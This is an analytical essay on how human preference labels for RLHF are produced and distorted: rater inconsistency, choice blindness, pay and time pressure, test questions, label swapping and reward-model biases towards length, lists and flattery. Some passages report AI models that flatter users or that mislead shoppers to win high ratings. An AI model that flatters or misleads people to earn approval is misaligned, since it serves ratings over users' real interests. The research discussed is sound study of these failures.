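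The researchers tested the effect on verdicts by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts, there were about 91 prompts. If it refers to both sets of changes combined, there were about 150, and removing the "inconsistent" raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

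Either way, the filter replaced a mixed panel with a stricter one, which will call more prompts harmful. Developers therefore have good reason to worry about who sits on small panels, but this isn't evidence that the excluded ratings were not preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Swapping the chosen answer

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. The experiment adapted research on "choice blindness", in which people chose between photographs of faces, received the one they had rejected, and usually explained why they had picked it.

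Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they saw the selected answer by itself and were asked to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, they instead saw the rejected answer, under a heading that said they had selected it. In 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), the explanation did not mention a mistake. Thirty-nine participants missed all four swaps. One participant had chosen an account of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

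The result does not show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. Participants chose before the swap, so it could not affect their original labels, and ordinary rating platforms do not secretly exchange the answers afterwards. A person can choose for a good reason and then fail to recognise one of two unfamiliar texts, especially without the other beside it. She may also suspect a mistake and say nothing. Nine participants who had reported no swap during the task described the manipulation in the final questionnaire.

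The explanations are more informative than the detection rate. Among those that did not report the swap, AI raters traced 69 (34.5% of all explanations) to the answer the participant had really chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Those participants evidently remembered something about their choice. Another 42 explanations drew on the answer swapped in, and 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it".

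The 42 are still a problem for developers who ask raters to justify their labels, because a plausible justification doesn't prove that the rater had that reason when she chose. They may also reflect weak preferences, since a rejected answer is easier to defend when it was nearly as good as the chosen one. Participants' original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close in quality. Showing someone the same pair again would be a better test of whether her preference is stable, and Wu names this as future work.

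### Choosing again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that did not. Ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

Participants preferred the same answer again in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% for the 46 answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 they had called "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. Some mismatches may also be milder than reversals, because participants could answer "about the same", which did not count as agreement. Still, participants were judging answers to their own questions, and they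 failed to repeat about a third of their choices. The researchers afterwards trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements.

Economists who use random-utility models, the family to which Bradley-Terry belongs, would not be troubled by this. They treat variation as a sign of a weak preference. If a rater picks A over B on 75% of occasions, the model fits a gap in scores to match and has captured her preference correctly. Such a rater would often contradict herself. If she picks A with probability $p$ each time, independently, two choices match with probability

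$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p = 0.75$, that is only 62.5%. The 68% in the experiment corresponds to $p = 0.8$, which is a fairly clear preference.

The same 68% would appear if people had fixed preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the other 64%. Even a third round wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since both predict three matching choices 52% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that random-utility models often suit constructed preferences, but object that they don't separate a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on wording or position.

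How much this matters depends on whether raters with no preference choose at random or lean towards something like length, as the voters with no tie button might. High reliability across a whole dataset doesn't rule out such a lean. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, two random halves of the human labels gave nearly the same overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. Random errors had mostly averaged out, but both halves came from people using the same screen, so any shared bias it caused would appear in both.

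Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent. This is evidence against blaming a few careless people, but it doesn't show that a normally careful person was paying attention when she rated "Hello" for the third time.

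There is direct evidence that raters read selectively. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred a prompt and two answers so that participants had to move the mouse over the text to read it. They collected three judgements on each of 1,000 pairs and found that participants disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. In about half of trials, participants reread something, most often the answer they eventually chose. They may have been checking a decision they had already made, or the rereading may have helped them make it. A rater can prefer accurate answers and still give a label that doesn't reflect that preference, because she missed an error in the last paragraph.

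People can give dependable answers on a rating screen, and some tasks produce almost none of these problems. For *PairPref* (2026), two people judging whether a user's stated preference applied to a given situation agreed 99.25% of the time. Nine people who rated 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave scores with an average correlation of 0.967. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gave stable judgements of how similar two answers were, even after a long delay and with the answers in reverse order. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, but expect more trouble with questions about political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

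### Stable judgements and considered ones

A judgement that passes every repeat test may still not be the one the developer wants. A rater might give the same label next month because she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developer also meant "kind". Conversely, a change of mind can be a sign of learning. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena to argue that people's standards have risen. Someone whose standards rise may hold a firm opinion of an answer and still score it lower a year later, when her opinion is just as firm.

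Comparing ordinary users with experts gives a rough idea of what more careful judgement changes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had experts judge some of the pairs that visitors had voted on. In contests involving Llama-2-13b, visitors agreed with the two experts 72.8% and 77.8% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In contests involving GPT-3.5-Turbo, there was hardly any gap. Visitors agreed with the two experts 73.8% and 83.1% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, found 72% agreement between users and experts and 77% among experts, excluding ties. Quick votes apparently miss some errors that experts catch, but experts still disagree with each other a good deal.

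More time can also change the standard people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's text than those who had to answer within four seconds. The slower group also had to write a justification, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. The slower verdicts weren't obviously better either, because judges and philosophers disagree about how far the text of a rule should outweigh its purpose. In the mouse-tracking study, longer reading times were associated with less agreement between raters, probably because people spend longer on difficult pairs. Natural reading time is therefore a poor test of whether slowing raters down would help.

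*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison, with ratings from the same people before and after they saw the result of a decision. The researchers gave 200 participants an imaginary shopping task with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The listings hid the features, so participants had to ask a chatbot. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model, rather than people, had supplied the training feedback for both chatbots.

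Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots equally before the outcome and more than a point apart afterwards. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase had served the participant.

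Participants rated single conversations and spent no real money. The researchers also told them what to want, so the experiment can't show whether people have preferences of their own about televisions. It does show clearly that people with a definite aim can give a misleading rating because they believe something false about the product, as Sam did with the wasabi. If the shoppers had rated the conversation again before learning the truth, they would probably have given much the same scores, so a consistency check would have missed the misleading ratings.

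## How raters' incentives differ from users'

The shoppers in that experiment only pretended to need a television, but they found out whether they had bought the right one. A paid rater rarely learns whether she judged an answer correctly. She submits her label and opens the next task, and if the answer was wrong, someone else acts on it.

### Four people and their reasons for clicking

Website visitors, paid raters, AI assistant users and voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) want different things, though an observer could treat the clicks of all four groups as revealed preferences. Assistant users click thumbs up under answers to their own questions, and LMArena voters type in their own questions before picking a winner.

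| | Wants at that moment | Who bears the consequences | What effort costs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitor | To reach the page | The visitor, later and in small amounts | Seconds of her own time | Nobody |
| Paid rater | To finish, get paid and keep the work | People who use the trained model | Minutes she could spend on the next paid task | The employer, using test questions, other raters or a reviewer |
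| Assistant user | Help with her own problem | The user, if she acts on the answer | One click, but much longer if she verifies the answer first | Nobody, though events may prove her wrong |
| Public voter | An answer, or a look at two chatbots | The voter if she uses the answer, and users of any model trained on her vote | Unpaid reading time | Nobody |

Only the rater has someone checking her work. She also has the least use for the answer she picks, so her only reasons to be careful are her pay, her conscience and her fear of losing the job. The user and the voter know better than any rater what they wanted, because they asked the question. But nobody corrects them when they approve an answer that is confidently wrong, and a thumbs up doesn't improve the answer they already have. Unless the user needs the facts herself, she has little reason to check them before she clicks.

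It would be a mistake, then, to treat users' clicks as a corrected version of raters' labels. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang's team, like users, asked their own questions, and the misleading chatbot still fooled them at first.

### What raters earn and how long they get

Pay varies so widely that there is hardly a typical rater. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs listed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, paid American raters $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Even within one kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times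 the rate of the worst, as AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* reports that managers decided how many hours contractors got, and some got none. One contractor lost the work about a week after starting, in an email that gave no reason. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints.

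Time limits affect the labels more directly. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, calls time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". He describes taking up AI training work after a career in government, where he had told his staff to check everything two or three times. His new employer made him install monitoring software and calculated his performance from the time he took. If he exceeded the limit, the system gave the task to someone else.

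A rater of Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in a passage reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Reading two such responses at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, which leaves 11 to check every fact in them. That isn't much if the subject is medical. One rater in Futurism's account pictured someone who had just learned they had bladder cancer sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing.

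Google replied that such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these raters' errors would distort Google's view of its models more than the models themselves. Salomons' account covers one person's experience with one employer. Both cases show employers who measure speed much more easily than care, but neither proves that RLHF labels in general come from people in a hurry.

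### When skimming pays

The figures in this example are purely illustrative. A rater earns 30 cents each time her label matches the one the developer accepts. If she skims, she matches 65% of the time. Careful reading raises that to 75% but takes four extra minutes, in which she could earn money at $15 an hour. For each task, careful reading brings in

$$(0.75 - 0.65) \times 30 = 3 \text{ cents}$$

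and costs her

$$\tfrac{4}{60} \times 1500 = 100 \text{ cents}.$$

So she is 97 cents better off if she skims. A match would have to be worth $10 before careful reading broke even.

Higher wages alone do not solve this. If the rater could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, the same four minutes would cost her $3.33. Paying her by the hour removes the temptation to skim, because the employer then pays for the extra reading, but a strict timer brings it back.

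The possibility of losing the job affects a rater's incentives much more than the 30 cents does. Suppose the developer checks each rater's last 200 labels and dismisses anyone who matches less than 70% of the time. Reading everything carefully would take $200 worth of a rater's time, which may be worth it if the job is hard to replace. But she can average 70% for half of that by reading only half the tasks carefully, plus a few more in case of bad luck, and she would sensibly choose the short ones. The developer would then get the least careful labels on the longest answers, where errors are easiest to miss.

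### Test questions and agreement scores

A developer who pays raters for matching answers needs a set of answers to compare theirs with. A common solution is to hide test questions with known answers among the ordinary tasks. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a simple version in which the rater gets a base wage, plus a bonus if she does well enough on the test. The company can't observe her effort, so she chooses the level that leaves her best off, weighing her expected pay against the burden of the work.

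Liu's team shows that when raters adjust their effort to the test, a longer test does not expose careless raters as quickly as ordinary statistics would suggest. If a rater is comfortably above the pass mark, a longer test makes her bonus more certain, so she can put in less effort. Her performance then drifts down towards the pass mark, where it is hard to design any test that reliably separates raters who deserve to pass from those who don't.

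A longer test can weaken the incentive to be careful if the pass mark is too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful raters get 95% of test questions right, skimmers get 85%, and the pass mark is 80%. On a test of 20 questions, careful raters pass 99.7% of the time and skimmers 83%. On a test of 100, careful raters practically always pass, but skimmers pass 93% of the time. If passing earns a $10 bonus, being careful adds about $1.70 to a rater's expected pay on the shorter test but only about 70 cents on the longer one. A company that lengthens the test therefore also has to raise the pass mark. At 90%, only about one skimmer in ten would pass the longer test, though a rater who knows this can still aim for 92% instead of 95%.

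Liu and colleagues conclude that test questions need clear answers and should look like ordinary tasks. They suggest using an existing reward model to find pairs in which it strongly favours one answer, then having people check those pairs. In their experiment with 90 people on Prolific, test questions the reward model had picked separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". They suggest that these questions also influence raters' behaviour more, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because a question can detect carelessness without making anyone more careful.

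If a reward model helps choose the questions used to test raters, the pairs it is most confident about will tend to be easy or to match preferences it has already learned. A rater could pass the test by skimming and still miss a false claim in the last paragraph of an answer in a harder pair. If the model has learned to favour answers with headings, the test may reward raters for favouring them too, unless the people checking the questions notice.

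Developers can also score raters by how often they agree with each other, which gives a rater a reason to guess what her colleagues will choose. If she prefers answer A but expects 60% of them to pick B, choosing B raises her chance of a match from 40% to 60%. At 30 cents a match, switching earns her an extra 6 cents on average, twice the reward for careful reading in the earlier example, and takes no extra time. If half of the raters who prefer A switch to B, a 60–40 split becomes 80–20, and the gap between the fitted Bradley-Terry scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39. The developer may mistake the added agreement for a sign that the labels are excellent.

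In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a second paper from the same research group, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that preference labels have no correct answer, so an expert who disagrees with a rater can't be sure whether the rater was careless or simply has different preferences. They propose checking whether raters give the same labels when asked again. They also find that a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than one paid for reaching a single pass mark. When the company checks four times as many labels, its losses from not seeing raters' effort fall to roughly a quarter with the steady bonus, but only to a little under half with the pass mark. These results are for large numbers of checked labels, and the steady bonus can be worse on a small sample.

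Both papers assume that careless raters label more randomly. This makes the problem easier, because random labels contradict each other and mostly average out. But a rater who saves time by always picking the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, so paying for consistency would reward her.

### What an extra step did to raters

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effects of effort and bonuses on 2,784 people from Prolific. Each person earned £1.95 for checking ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Everyone marked each figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type in the right value for any they marked incorrect.

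That extra step made people less willing to say the AI was wrong, so they accepted more of its errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. These changes largely offset each other. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the researchers found no difference once they controlled for personal characteristics and the time people took. A manager who watched only accuracy would have missed a systematic shift in the errors. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If nearly all of them had been wrong, the same reluctance to correct would have lowered accuracy.

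Asking raters for a written explanation only when they call an answer unsafe would be a mild form of obstruction. A developer could easily add this requirement to a rating screen, probably to encourage careful judgements, and end up with fewer reports of unsafe answers.

Beck's team offered half of the participants an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no effect. The offer was worth 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning, so raters might reasonably have ignored it. The researchers also suspect that people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules, and a bonus could not have taught them emissions accounting in ten minutes. The paper cites earlier studies of performance pay, which had mixed results.

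The result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the skimming example. These participants had little financial reason to be accurate, yet they spent 48 seconds on a typical later table, and some wrote to the researchers to say how motivated they were. But most people can stay conscientious for ten tables, and a short, one-off task is very different from a full shift under time pressure.

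Attitudes to AI made more difference than money. People sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the attitude survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts, and Beck's team considers this group the closest to an ordinary pool of raters. Developers who recruit people keen to work with AI may therefore be selecting raters who trust it too much. However, this experiment tested corrections to an AI's suggestions, and such trust might matter less when raters compare two AI outputs.

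Working conditions could also give many raters the same bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that sustained stress may change what raters favour, and that people working for the same company under the same conditions may change in the same direction. Agreement checks would not reveal this, because the raters would still agree with each other. The paper proposes a test but reports no measurements yet. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so it may not apply to raters doing tasks such as comparing two recipes.

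### Raters who want to teach the AI something

Raters know that their labels will train an AI, and this may change what they choose. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

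*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants and sums of $1 to $6 at stake. Across the experiments, people who thought they were training an AI held out more for fair splits than people who did not, even when they would never benefit from the trained AI. They kept up the new behaviour when they came back later and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI.

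Kool said that participants who rejected offers that felt unfair might "just be taking the easy way out", rather than sacrificing money to make AI fairer. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that support his caution. In these, the AI would learn how to respond to proposals in a later session, and participants could earn the most by accepting unfair offers and teaching it to do the same. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they acted more on intuition than on a calculated plan.

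Every paid rater who understands her job knows she is training an AI, so a developer has no labels she gave without that knowledge for comparison. It is not clear that this is a problem. A person can enjoy flattery and still think that an AI should not flatter people. If she rejects a flattering answer because she is training a model, her label may be closer to her considered judgement than the thumbs up she would give the same answer in private. Sen's objection applies here, since what pleases her and what she thinks ought to happen are different things. A developer who pools raters' labels with users' clicks may be combining judgements about how an AI should behave with signs of what pleases users.

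Some raters could also misreport on purpose. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan on people who exaggerate their preferences to influence the combined result. If a developer averages five people's estimates of how likely it is that answer A is better, someone who believes 60% can raise the average by eight points by reporting 100%. Hao and Duan propose learning over time whose reports are most accurate and adjusting for it. But raters have a reason to exaggerate only if they care about the outcome, which may be more likely for answers about an election than for summaries of a phone manual. For most paid work, saving effort is a more obvious motive than manipulating the model.

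### Taste and compliance

Developers often want raters to apply guidelines that define a good answer rather than follow their own taste. A conscientious rater who finds refusals irritating will still choose one if the guidelines favour it. Her label will be the same as that of a colleague who personally prefers the refusal.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe this arrangement as a mixture of a survey and content moderation. As in a survey, developers choose a group of people, ask them questions and combine their answers. But the developers also tell raters beforehand how to interpret "good" behaviour, and then filter out or collapse disagreement. These steps go well beyond the effects of question wording in the driving game, and the resulting labels do not measure raters' opinions in the way a poll measures public opinion.

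A content moderator is supposed to apply rules that she did not write. D'Alonzo's team argues that RLHF resembles content moderation because it determines what a model may produce, but that its rules are harder to scrutinise because developers build them into the model through training. The team also finds that developers are vague, by survey standards, about what they are measuring and whose views the raters represent. This criticism is based on OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it may not apply equally to every company, and private guidelines could be clearer than the published accounts.

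Test questions reinforce compliance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that when designers test raters against the designers' own labels, they are treating raters as extensions of their own judgement. It quotes OpenAI's team on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". The team screened raters using a threshold of 75% agreement with its own labels. Hiring people to apply a standard is fine, and for medical safety it is probably better than asking them what they like. But it is misleading for the developer to call the result "human preferences", because raters with other preferences may have failed the test or learned to hide them.

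For the same reason, agreement between raters is a confusing measure of quality. Raters should agree when they are applying one standard or checking a fact, but the developer should expect some disagreement when they are supposed to represent the public. A payment scheme that penalizes disagreement then removes information the developer wanted.

### What public voters and paid raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the qualities that people reward in seven datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. They trained a small neural network to describe the differences between the answers in each remaining pair using a handful of features, and a language model put those features into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

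| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public voters) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (recruited raters) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (recruited raters) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
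| | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit (site users) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena's voters penalized refusals more than anything else. Movva's team checked examples and confirmed that these were appropriate refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an answer that contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer over the refusal. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

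This fits what the two groups stand to gain. Someone who types a toxic request into LMArena presumably wants it answered and gains nothing from a refusal. Any harm from the answer will often fall on somebody else. The recruited rater doesn't need the answer, and she is judging on behalf of people she will never meet. Not needing the answer makes her careless in the skimming example, but it may make her a better judge here.

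The datasets can't establish that incentives caused the difference, because the people, prompts, answers and instructions also differed. Movva's team also warns that the features may only correlate with whatever people were responding to. In Community Alignment, another dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Sustainability turned out to be mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the raters may have had no objection to it and only wanted what the question asked for, such as a restaurant recommendation.

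Still, the effect of refusals was large enough to matter in training. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly rejected a refusal. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time. After the reversals, it scored 46.2%, with no loss on the other tests. The reversals improved safety, but they should not be mistaken for corrections of voters' slips, since many of those voters might reject the refusal again after a week's reflection. The researchers overruled them because a person's own preference about a toxic request is a poor guide to how a model should respond to it.

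### Who gains from a wrong click

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a website can profit when a user clicks "accept" by mistake, whereas a developer who pays for a mistaken label has to train on it. Even so, developers can easily neglect labeling errors.

Accurate labels cost money, so trying to save money can lead to wrong labels even when nobody wants them. Cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 doubles the number of labels an employer gets for an hour's pay. If the company that supplies the raters gets paid for labels that pass the checks, it may have even less reason than the developer to care about accuracy. Outlook Business' *Google's AI moderators fired for demanding better pay, trying to unionise* reports that GlobalLogic's first "super raters", who included writers and teachers, earned $28 to $32 an hour, and that the company later brought in cheaper workers through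 other contractors.

When the clicks come from users, the developer's motives become more like a website owner's. People return to products they enjoy, so a developer can profit from answers that please users but serve them badly. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because the model had become too flattering. Public votes also affect a company's reputation. When Movva's team recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a developer who wanted to rank higher under the original labels had a reason to make its model refuse less.

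For paid comparisons, then, the cookie evidence is a poor guide to the direction of errors, but a better guide to what people do when one option takes more work, as the typed corrections suggest. It is more useful on both points for thumbs-up buttons and public votes. Even there, a developer who finds that a rating screen produces bad labels usually has a commercial reason to change it, whereas a website has a commercial reason to keep a banner that it knows produces mistaken acceptances.

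## What training does with errors in the labels

Random clicks mostly average out, but raters can also have consistent biases. Some may favour the answer on the left, whatever it contains, and others may favour a feature of the answers, such as length or flattery. These two kinds of bias affect a model trained on thousands of labels very differently.

### Two pulls of the same size

One extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula is enough to compare these habits. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores that two answers would earn on considered judgement, and let $b$ stand for anything else that pulls the rater towards A:

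$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

Suppose that A is truly better by 0.4. With no pull, raters choose it 59.9% of the time.

If raters have a pull of 0.8 towards the left-hand answer and the developer shuffles the order, A gets 76.9% of choices when it is on the left and 40.1% when it is on the right. Over many labels it averages 58.5%, so the reward model still scores A higher, but fits a gap of 0.34 instead of 0.4. Random clicking has a similar effect. If raters had no pull to the left but tossed a coin for one label in five, A would get 57.9% of choices and the fitted gap would be 0.32.

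Shuffling which side each answer appears on doesn't remove a bias caused by the answer itself. Suppose B is longer, and its length adds 0.8 to its appeal on either side of the screen. Then $b$ is −0.8 in every comparison, A gets only 40.1% of choices, and the reward model learns that B is better by 0.4. Collecting more labels makes chance less likely to reverse this mistake. A's chance of winning a majority is about one in four with 11 labels, about 2% with 101, and practically zero with 1,001.

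A developer can't detect the problem from the labels alone, because raters who thought carefully and considered B better by 0.4 would also choose A 40% of the time. To find out whether length misled the actual raters, the developer could check the facts in both answers.

A screen's design can also produce errors that shuffling won't remove. If a small text window makes raters skip the ends of long answers, as participants in the mouse-tracking study tended to do, their labels will favour answers whose mistakes come late, whichever side of the screen those answers are on.

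### Swapping labels on purpose

Participants in Wu's experiment seldom noticed when their chosen answer was switched. Wu also tested how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then trained two reward models on the data, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers on separate test pairs, and estimates that this gap halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

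Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model agrees with the dataset's label, fell much more slowly. These are the figures for DeBERTa:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Pairs on which the model's pick changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With errors in 10% of the labels, the model changed its pick on about one pair in nine. Accuracy hardly moved, because roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the damage. Statistical tests did detect it, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers don't ordinarily have.

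A halved gap can still leave the ranking unchanged. Swapping 10% of labels at random has the same average effect as replacing 20% with coin tosses, which in the worked example shrank A's lead without reversing it. Even a much larger lead can shrink sharply. If 99% of raters prefer A, the fitted gap is 4.6. Swapping 16.3% of their labels lowers A's share to 83% and the gap to 1.6, though A is still clearly ahead. The weaker scores matter later, because the developer weighs them against the penalty for drifting from the original model.

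Label errors did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, DeBERTa's pick changed on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed only 23%. Wu attributes this to reward models learning a disproportionate amount from close pairs. The loss formula gives some reason to doubt that explanation, since a swapped label pushes the scores harder on a clear pair than on a close one. But if the result holds for other datasets, it is a problem for developers, because raters also contradict themselves most often on close pairs.

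Wu tested whether worse reward models lead to worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, and Wu scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Selection improved that score by 0.335 when the model doing the selecting was trained on clean labels, but by about zero when half the labels were swapped. Every corrupted model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

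The zero was inevitable, because swapping half the labels makes them random. The rising scores were also inevitable, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of four, whatever the numbers measure. Rising scores are therefore useless as a sign of progress, but a developer who tracks only the reward model's scores during training is relying on them. The test also used only selection and did not train a chatbot, and its judge was trained on labels that Wu thinks were already 10% to 15% wrong.

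Deliberately swapping labels at random only approximates the errors a rating screen causes. Random swaps occur regardless of the answers' content, whereas a bias towards longer answers changes labels mainly where the better answer is shorter. So 16.3% and 32.6% are not safe limits for interface errors, because a much smaller share of wrong labels could reverse the ranking for one kind of question without affecting the rest.

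The experiment gave weak evidence that random errors can increase a systematic one. As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between an answer's length and DeBERTa's score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random swaps can't favour long answers, so the added bias towards length presumably came from the model or the training procedure, and became more visible as the labels became less informative.

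### Length, lists and jargon

In real labels, the preference for longer answers can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The preference can also be fairly small in reward models. In *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, the answers that a reward model chose were 7.5% longer than those it rejected. It picked the longest of five candidates for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

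Averages like these can hide a stronger reliance on surface features, which shows only when the answer with more of a feature isn't the better one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, people slightly preferred answers with less of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model clearly favoured answers with more (+0.36).

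The researchers then looked at the data that had trained the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A preference of that size need not be an error, because technical terms in ordinary answers often come from someone who knows the subject, and raters who want expertise will tend to choose them. But the rewriting added technical terms without adding knowledge, and the reward models still produced higher scores for them.

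The exaggeration wasn't universal. Reward models' choices about structure differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs, and the models scored flattering answers higher about as often as people preferred them. A developer therefore can't attribute flattery entirely to the reward model.

Some developers have overcorrected for the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and a wrong answer to school maths problems, then padded the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older model could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data meant to eliminate the preference for wordiness, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

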